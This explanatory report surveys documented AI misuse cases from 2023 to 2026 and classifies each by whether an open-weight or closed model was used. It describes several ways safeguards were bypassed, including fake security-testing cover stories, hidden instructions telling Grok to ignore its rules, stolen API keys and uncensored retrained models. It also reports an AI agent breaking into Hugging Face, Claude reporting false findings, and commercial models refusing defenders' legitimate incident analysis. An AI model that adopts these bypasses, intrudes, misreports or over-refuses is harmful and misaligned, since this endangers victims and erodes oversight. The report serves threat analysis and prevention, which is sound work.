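# Documented AI misuse and whether it involved open-weight or closed models

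## What counts as AI misuse, and how is the model identified?

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm or prepare to cause it. The models are mostly large language models, which write text and code, and generators of images, audio and video. Since 2023, people have used them to break into computers, defraud strangers, spread propaganda, make sexual images of people without their consent, and plan violence. Some used closed models, which stay on their developer's servers, and others used open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

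Whether someone misused an open-weight or a closed model matters for prevention, because a developer can cut off a customer's access to a closed model but can't take back a downloaded copy. Misuse of closed models is also more likely to become known, because a company can read the traffic on its own servers. This skews what the public hears about, a distortion called visibility bias.

### What the definition leaves out

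The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use in nearly the same way, as using something "to intentionally cause harm". Preparation also counts as misuse here, so a fraudster has misused the model even if a company closes the account before the first email goes out.

Misuse here excludes laboratory tests in which researchers get a model to write an attack program to find out whether it can, because there is no victim and no intent to harm anyone. It also excludes harm that no person intended. For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous agent (a model connected to tools to carry out a series of actions) had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal security tests and named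 an unreleased research model as the main driver. The incident was serious, but it is classed here as a malfunction.

The third exclusion is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a stronger "teacher" model's abilities by imitating its answers. Google announced in February 2026 that commercially motivated actors had tried this on its Gemini chatbot, in one case with more than 100,000 prompts, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). Google regards this as theft of intellectual property. We exclude it because the injured party is the model's owner, and nobody has yet used the copy against anyone.

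The definition of misuse depends on intent, which is hard to infer from a request. While cleaning up after the July intrusion, Hugging Face staff gave the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis. The models refused because the material looked like an attack, so the staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Attackers and defenders can submit the same text, so a case counts as misuse only if something besides the text shows the user's intent.

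### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights online for download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against calling such models "open source", because developers often publish the weights but not the training data and code. The paper adds that a licence forbidding misuse is hard to enforce, and cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

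Some models fall between open and closed. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use to models published with all their code and data. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concedes that a two-way split is crude but draws the decisive line where the public can download the weights. If the public can't download them, the developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor for abuse or switch the model off.

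The terms "open-weight" and "closed" apply to individual models, and one company can offer both kinds. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and in August 2025 it also released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss.

### Four routes to a phishing email

A fraudster might want a model to write phishing emails, which are made to look like they come from a bank so that people give away their passwords. There are four ways to get a model to do this, and they differ in who can interfere.

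| Route | Who sees the request | What can refuse it | Who can ban the user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, closed model | Developer | The model and the developer's filters | Developer | Developer |
| Stolen access, closed model | Developer | The model and the developer's filters | Developer, but the ban lands on the account's owner | Developer |
| Hosted open-weight model | Host | The model and the host's filters | Host | Host, from its own servers only |
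| Self-hosted model | Only the user | The model, until the user alters it | Nobody | Nobody |

With an ordinary account, the fraudster types the request into a chatbot, which sends it to the developer's servers. The model may decline, and if it doesn't, a separate filter may catch the request or the answer. Staff can later review the account's history and close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists further controls, including limiting how fast one customer can send requests and discontinuing the model. OpenAI used a form of the latter in April 2025, when it pulled an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found it flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm. The fraudster may still get around these controls by saying the email is for staff training or by opening a new account.

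Stolen access means using a closed model through someone else's account or API key, the credential that a program presents when it calls a model. The developer sees the same words and can refuse them just as well. What it loses is the person. The name and the payment card belong to the victim of the theft, and cancelling the key stops the fraudster only until he has another one. (Stealing a key is a much smaller thing than stealing the weights. A thief with the weights of a closed model could run it out of its developer's sight, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.)

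A hosted open-weight model runs on the servers of a third party, which sells access to it much as the developer of a closed model would. The host can choose to read requests, add filters and ban customers, but the company that trained the model normally sees none of this activity. If one host turns a fraudster away, another may offer the identical model, which can't happen when a single company holds the weights.

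The self-hosted route has no such middleman. The fraudster downloads the model and runs it on a computer he owns or rents. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), "there is no centralized point" from which the developer could watch. Deleting the model from a download site makes it harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch off any filter that ships with the weights.

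A downloaded model keeps the refusals that its developers trained into the weights. In *Ransomware 3.0*, a laboratory study at New York University, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) had the two gpt-oss models direct a simulated ransomware attack, in which malicious software steals or locks files and demands payment. The larger model refused to read out private files so often that this step succeeded in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the type of machine. The smaller model succeeded in 90 percent or more. However, a user who hosts the model can repeat a refused request indefinitely without losing an account, try a different model, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, usually called uncensored models.

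Even here, mail providers, banks and victims still see the emails, but they can't see how the emails were written.

### How investigators learn which model it was

Provider logs are the best evidence of which model was used, but weaker evidence of everything else. They record which of a developer's models responded, when, and what it wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that pasted its own attack script into Gemini. The script revealed the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Motive is harder to establish from logs. Another group, linked to China, told Gemini that it was taking part in a hacking competition, and Google acknowledges that the same prompts from a real contestant would have been harmless.

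Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The company chooses which cases to publish, and Ars Technica observed that Google portrays itself as both victim and hero in these self-written assessments. The logs also cover only one company's products. A Gemini user may also have used a self-hosted model, and Google would have no record of that.

Malicious code can be as good as a log for identifying a model, or better, because independent analysts can read it. A program that calls a model while it runs needs a model name or a service address. PROMPTSTEAL, a Russian spying tool, contains the name of an open-weight Qwen model. An experimental program that Google calls PROMPTFLUX contains a Gemini key and requests the "latest" version of one Gemini model, so the code identifies the model family but not the exact release. A service address alone is weaker evidence because much self-hosting software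 accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Raz and colleagues built their prototype around that format so that they could use nearly any model, closed or open. The code of QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and keys, doesn't identify a model because the program sends its instructions to whatever AI tools the victim has installed. Code also can't show whether anyone used it on a victim or which model helped write it.

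Published text is poor evidence of which model wrote it. Propagandists and fraudsters sometimes paste a chatbot's refusal into a post by mistake. This shows that they used a chatbot, but only occasionally which one. Even a model's name in the text isn't conclusive, since a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its stock phrases. Guesses based on style alone are very weak evidence. Some developers hide a statistical signal, called a watermark, in their models' text, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that such signals are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

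Seized devices are the only source that can show self-hosted use directly, because the weights and chat history may still be on the disk. Court papers based on them carry more weight than a press release because the defence can contest them, though an indictment is still an allegation. These papers exist only where the police can reach a suspect, and they appear months or years later. Prosecutors who need to prove fraud also have no particular reason to record which model the suspect used.

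The remaining evidence is what offenders themselves say. A confession is good evidence if it matches a chat history, but sellers' advertisements are unreliable. Google's analysts, who follow English- and Russian-language criminal forums, found that sellers of illicit AI tools used much the same marketing language as legitimate companies and offered subscription tiers and paid extras. Almost every notable tool promised help with phishing. A seller who has only relabeled someone else's chatbot has good reason to call it his own uncensored model, and a buyer can't easily tell the difference.

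### PromptLock, a case that wasn't one

On 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, found a kind of program he had never seen before, and ESET announced it the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025). ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program sent fixed instructions to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and ran the code the model returned, which searched the victim's files, copied them out and encrypted them. Someone in the United States had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but ESET knew nothing else about the uploader.

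The team behind *Ransomware 3.0* uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, according to lead author Md Raz, whose account appears in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*. ESET learned two days after the announcement that the program was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET added a correction to its post on 3 September. The experiments took place in an isolated environment, and the program won't function outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

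ESET's original wording was more careful than its headline. In a press release dated 27 August, ESET said that it "considers PromptLock a proof of concept", and in its research post it said that nobody had seen the program in an actual attack. But CyberScoop summed up the August announcement as a claim to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", and Raz himself said that framing was why the coverage was so broad. ESET stands by the label "first known AI-powered ransomware", which is defensible if ransomware means a type of program but misleads readers who take it to mean a crime.

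ESET correctly identified the model from the code, which named gpt-oss-20b. Raz and colleagues ran that model and its larger version on their own server. They chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests or suspended the account. But the code didn't show who had written it or why, so it couldn't establish whether this was misuse. In November 2025, two months after the correction, Google's threat tracker still listed PromptLock in its table of AI-enabled malware, marked as an experimental proof of concept but with no mention of the university. Anyone who counts cases from such tables will include a laboratory test as a case of open-weight misuse.

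### The sorting rule

From here on, each case of misuse goes under one of four headings according to the model that the evidence identifies.

- **Closed:** the evidence points to a closed model, whether the person used an ordinary account or stolen access.
- **Open-weight:** it points to an open-weight model, hosted or self-hosted, in its original form or uncensored.
- **Both:** it places at least one model of each kind in the same operation.
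- **Unknown:** it shows that someone used AI and doesn't establish which kind. A seller's boast or a turn of phrase, with nothing to back it up, leaves a case here.

A case listed as "closed" may also have involved an open-weight model that nobody saw, because a provider can't rule that out from its logs. PromptLock has no entry.

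## Which documented cases used closed models?

Nearly all the documented cases involving closed models were reported by OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), which monitor their own customers. Each company bans accounts it considers abusive and describes some of them in threat reports, usually naming the product but not the exact version. The evidence for one other case, an explosion in Las Vegas, came from the police.

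### Modest help, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's first threat report, in February 2024, covered five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to look things up, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing text, and OpenAI thought the models added little to what they could do without AI. Three months later, OpenAI described five propaganda campaigns. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within a single community, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or violence.

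Google's January 2025 study of Gemini found that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used the chatbot, with Iranian groups using it most. Google similarly concluded that it saved these groups time but did not give them new kinds of attack.

Fraudsters also began to use chatbots to get jobs and do the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described people who used AI to get hired as IT workers under false pretences. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Koreans who held remote programming jobs this way and seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude.

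OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025. One was a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing and malware. OpenAI's October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that these users also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Asking about DeepSeek doesn't show that they used it, so this case is still classified as "closed".

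### "Date Bait", a romance scam

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer behind a scam it calls "Date Bait". The scammers targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely worked in Cambodia. Some users effectively admitted to scamming, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

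The scam began with social media adverts for an escort service, "Klub Romantis", with text and a logo from ChatGPT. A link in the advert led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the target on to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human workers and automated replies kept the conversation going until a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the target to pay for a series of "tasks", such as a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid it. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. (That is about $1,200. OpenAI's caption has $12,000, apparently a slip.)

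The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports on how much they hoped to take from each victim.

OpenAI estimates that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Its evidence is mostly what the scammers typed, which suggested hundreds of conversations at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify those figures, and the scammers had reason to exaggerate them to their bosses. OpenAI also thinks the targeted adverts did much to draw people in. The model's clearest contribution was fluent Indonesian for a criminal business whose managers spoke Chinese.

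### "Dark Clark", a propaganda campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that the company named "Dark Clark". The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI doesn't serve customers in Russia, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location.

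The Russian operators controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired researchers in Latin America in her name, and the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre produced more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Much of that output was original research by the staff rather than AI text, according to Antoniuk (2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

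OpenAI said that the operators of the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases the company didn't see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also describes operatives who used the chatbot to update their bosses.

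The exceptions did some damage, though. Antoniuk reports that ChatGPT produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a clip the group released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. A supposed employee of the state water company claimed in the clip that the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

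The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press did run stories about this. But OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

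OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, the highest score it had given any campaign. The scale measures how far a campaign spread, not how much AI contributed, and the two weren't closely linked in OpenAI's other cases either. An Iranian group that relied on ChatGPT much more directly scored 4. It used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names, and placed almost 100 of them. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese cluster that had generated comments and images attacking US tariffs, with no sign that they shifted public opinion.

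A fake Israeli think tank is an intermediate case. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). ChatGPT had written only the posts advertising the site, and the campaign scored at the lower end of 3.

Dark Clark may also be connected to Politology, a group that used Claude and is a successor to the propaganda network of the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for some of its earlier stunts, but OpenAI couldn't establish that the same people were behind both. In July 2026, according to Lautman, the investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic.

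A tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to an account in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a Russian-speaking user had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station, along with staff contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. The case is unusual because the investigators found it before Anthropic did and had their own evidence of who was paying.

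### From writing code to breaking in

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a criminal who let Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands, carry out much of an attack. The criminal stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The attack may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

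The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the threatening notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. It didn't report how much anyone paid, and the examples it published are simulations rather than the criminal's own files, so readers have to trust its description.

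In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. The operators broke the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company.

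Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so the percentage can mislead. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to confirm its account.

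The September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is better on this point because it includes network addresses and other traces for several cases. The misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic notes that these two have extra safeguards against harmful hacking tasks. That may explain the finding, but it covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

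The most sophisticated group in the report is GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

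GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to phish to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though people still made each targeting decision. Spies normally lose a tool once security companies learn to recognise it, and building a new one takes time. This group had AI agents check whether antivirus products had caught its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it escaped detection.

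In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of infecting hotel guests' devices through the Wi-Fi, which the group used to reach people connected with Ukraine. This supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the account of Claude's part in them depends on Anthropic's logs.

### Malware that calls Gemini

In the Anthropic cases, a person directed the model during the attack. PROMPTFLUX, the experimental program described in Google's November 2025 report, automatically prompts Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it.

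PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had switched off the part that would install the rewritten code, and Google found no sign that the program could break into a victim's network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. The program certainly used Gemini, but its purpose is unclear. Google couldn't identify the developer and suspected a criminal mainly because the file names resembled the bait that financially motivated criminals use. That is weak evidence, since PromptLock was also taken for criminal malware and turned out to be a research prototype. PROMPTFLUX is therefore one of the weaker cases of closed-model misuse.

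Google reported a similar program, HONESTCUE, in the February 2026 edition of its threat tracker. HONESTCUE uses Gemini to generate the code for its next stage, then runs that code in the computer's memory, where antivirus software is less likely to find it. Google didn't connect it to any known group.

### Hacking with other people's keys

Banning an account works only if the account belongs to the attacker. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign using only stolen access. He attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, as well as the companies that supply their software.

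The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for API keys that their owners had left inside by mistake. It tested each key and rotated among the working ones, so that his requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. He used Claude to find and exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites, which let him take over at least four sites. Agents did much of the scouting and checked one another's findings, using Claude and other AI models that Anthropic doesn't identify.

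He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets. The data he stole included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records showing people's political opinions. He combined this with older leaks to build a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for supporters of the movement he opposed. Anthropic argues that until recently this would have taken many skilled people. That is plausible given the volume of work, but Anthropic has no comparison with what he could have done alone.

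Professional criminals also steal keys. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters found an AI key in a victim's systems and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

The market for stolen access also makes it harder to tell which model someone used. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their real Anthropic credentials, so some criminals who believe they used Claude may never have done so.

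### Weapons and biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers weapons. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for attack drones that could select targets, including people, without human approval, and they tested parts of it on real hardware. A defence researcher in China built a program for planning how to jam and suppress air defences, then set its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Alongside Claude, he ran a self-hosted model that Anthropic doesn't name. It was probably open-weight, but a military institute could have trained its own, so the case stays under "closed" with a question mark.

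The five biological cases are harder to classify because they involve working scientists whose research could help to treat disease or to make biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and without evidence of intent, the cases fall outside this report's definition of misuse. They still show how people get around a provider's controls. In one case, a platform gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Its developer added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

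### Two bombings

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Six days later police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

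Livelsberger had asked about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available online and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The questions police described look like ones a search engine could answer, and he was a special forces soldier with years of training. ChatGPT probably saved him some time. Police and OpenAI agree that he used ChatGPT, so the identification of the model is solid.

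A bombing in Palm Springs, California, looks similar but has to be classed as "unknown". On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic, injuring four other people. In June federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with chemicals. Their complaint cites records of Bartkus looking for information about explosives in an "AI chat application", but it doesn't name the program. Park died in custody later that month, so there will be no trial where the program might be named.

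## Which documented cases used open-weight models?

Most of what is known about misuse of open-weight models comes from malicious code, decoy servers, seized computers and offenders' own accounts, because there are no developer logs to consult.

### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT went on sale in mid-2023 on HackForums, an English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. The seller promoted it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime blog, traced his account to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said about 200 people had paid for the service. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000, and *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal AI services, lists a subscription at €109 a month.

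The programmer said WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. His claim is more credible than most sellers' claims because it revealed to customers that they could use a free model instead of buying from him. This report therefore lists WormGPT as open-weight.

In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext used WormGPT to write an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". One email is weak evidence of uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. WormGPT's programmer told Krebs on Security that it was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT once a user had bypassed its refusals. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, based on four criminal forums and marketplaces, describes users who suspected that some WormGPT-style tools were scams.

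By August the programmer had begun to block requests about ransomware, financial crime and murder, but he still told forum users that WormGPT could write malware that antivirus software would not detect. He closed the service soon afterwards and blamed the bad publicity, according to Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group. None of these accounts connects WormGPT to a particular victim.

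Other sellers kept using the name, for products with different models behind them.

| Product | First advertised | Model | Evidence for the model | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | Mid-2023 | GPT-J | The developer's statement | Open-weight |
| xzin0vich-WormGPT | October 2024 | Mixtral | Tests by Cato Networks | Open-weight |
| keanu-WormGPT | February 2025 | Grok | Tests by Cato Networks | Closed |
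| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Undisclosed | None | Unknown |

Cato Networks, a security firm, examined two of these products in 2025. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that customers used both through Telegram chatbots. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The other sent customers' requests to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, along with hidden instructions to ignore Grok's rules. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Cato researcher Vitaly Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise those instructions and cancel the seller's API keys, though the seller could return with new ones. Mistral cannot cut off a seller who runs Mixtral on their own server.

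The makers of WormGPT 4 won't say whether it runs on their own model or bypasses the refusals of someone else's, so the underlying model is unknown. They charge $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. When Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, the tool wrote a working script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, and a ransom note to go with it. The model behind KawaiiGPT, a free rival that appeared in July 2025, is also unknown. Its creator says he built the model himself, but nobody has confirmed this.

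### PROMPTSTEAL, spyware that consults a hosted model

The evidence is much better for PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG. Its code includes the name of the model it uses, and in June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, was using the program in attacks on Ukraine.

PROMPTSTEAL is malware disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it to make pictures, it sends prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returns Windows commands that collect details of the computer and its network and copy the victim's documents into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them, then sends everything to the hackers. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language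 model in a live operation, as PROMPTFLUX, which calls Gemini, was still unfinished.

These commands are routine, and APT28 could have written them into the program. Requesting them from a model may make the malware harder to recognise, since the commands are no longer in its code. But PROMPTSTEAL reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access tokens, so Hugging Face can stop a copy of the malware from getting commands by cancelling the token it depends on or refusing its requests.

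### CopyCop, a network of fake news sites

CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that runs websites posing as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. The security company Recorded Future counted at least 300 new sites between January and September 2025 in its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). It says the operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. The network fills the sites with real news stories rewritten by a language model, so that the occasional invented scandal does not stand out.

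The network probably began with a Western commercial model and then moved to self-hosted, uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Several pieces of evidence suggest this move. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that Russian military intelligence was paying for Dougan's AI servers. In March 2025, a web address tied to Dougan showed the login page of a common program for chatting with self-hosted models. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. He also showed French television a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

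Recorded Future considers self-hosting very likely, and the evidence justifies that. Its evidence for the exact version is much weaker. One CopyCop article contained a stray message from the model that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff and then picked its two most popular uncensored versions. But the cutoff dates that models report are often wrong, and popularity doesn't show which version Dougan downloaded.

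CopyCop's articles contained other leftover model output, including a statement that the text to be rewritten was unclear. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why the operators struggled to produce clean articles. CopyCop became influential through its forged documents and fake whistleblower videos, with help from pro-Russian influencers, rather than through its AI articles. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news.

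### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI learned from activity on a ChatGPT account about a much larger operation that also used other models. In mid-October 2025, the account's user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from supposed foreign residents, and accusations that she was on the far right.

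About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it next to cartoons of Takaichi on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The campaign had gone ahead, but hardly anyone noticed. The most-viewed video had four views by late November, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

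The evidence doesn't establish that this was substitution, where a user moves to another model after one refuses, although it looks like it. An account on Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think its own models made them. Nobody has identified the model that did. People may also have written the plan and the posts themselves instead of using another model.

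The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents around the world, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real activity, such as a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian and a website that published dissidents' personal details, but it couldn't inspect the local models. The wider operation counts as "both" because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT and the reports describe open-weight models, though the user's account is the only evidence that open-weight models were used.

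### Sexual images

The worst documented harm from open-weight image generators is probably child sexual abuse imagery. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. In its October 2023 report, *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*, the foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody would detect them.

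An image rarely shows which model made it, so the evidence that offenders use open-weight models comes largely from what they tell one another about their tools. On these forums they discussed Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on a good home computer. The problem has since spread to video, and the foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts thought the most realistic ones came from freely available models that offenders had adapted, but the totals don't separate videos made with open-weight models from those made with closed ones.

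A US criminal case provides firmer evidence about one offender's tools. In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of young children, citing images and prompts from his laptop. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account for sending such images.

The largest known episode of this kind on a closed model began in late December 2025, when users of X replied to photographs, mostly of women, with requests that Grok undress the person or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. From a sample of 20,000 Grok images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That figure isn't comparable with the foundation's count of criminal images, because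 the group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

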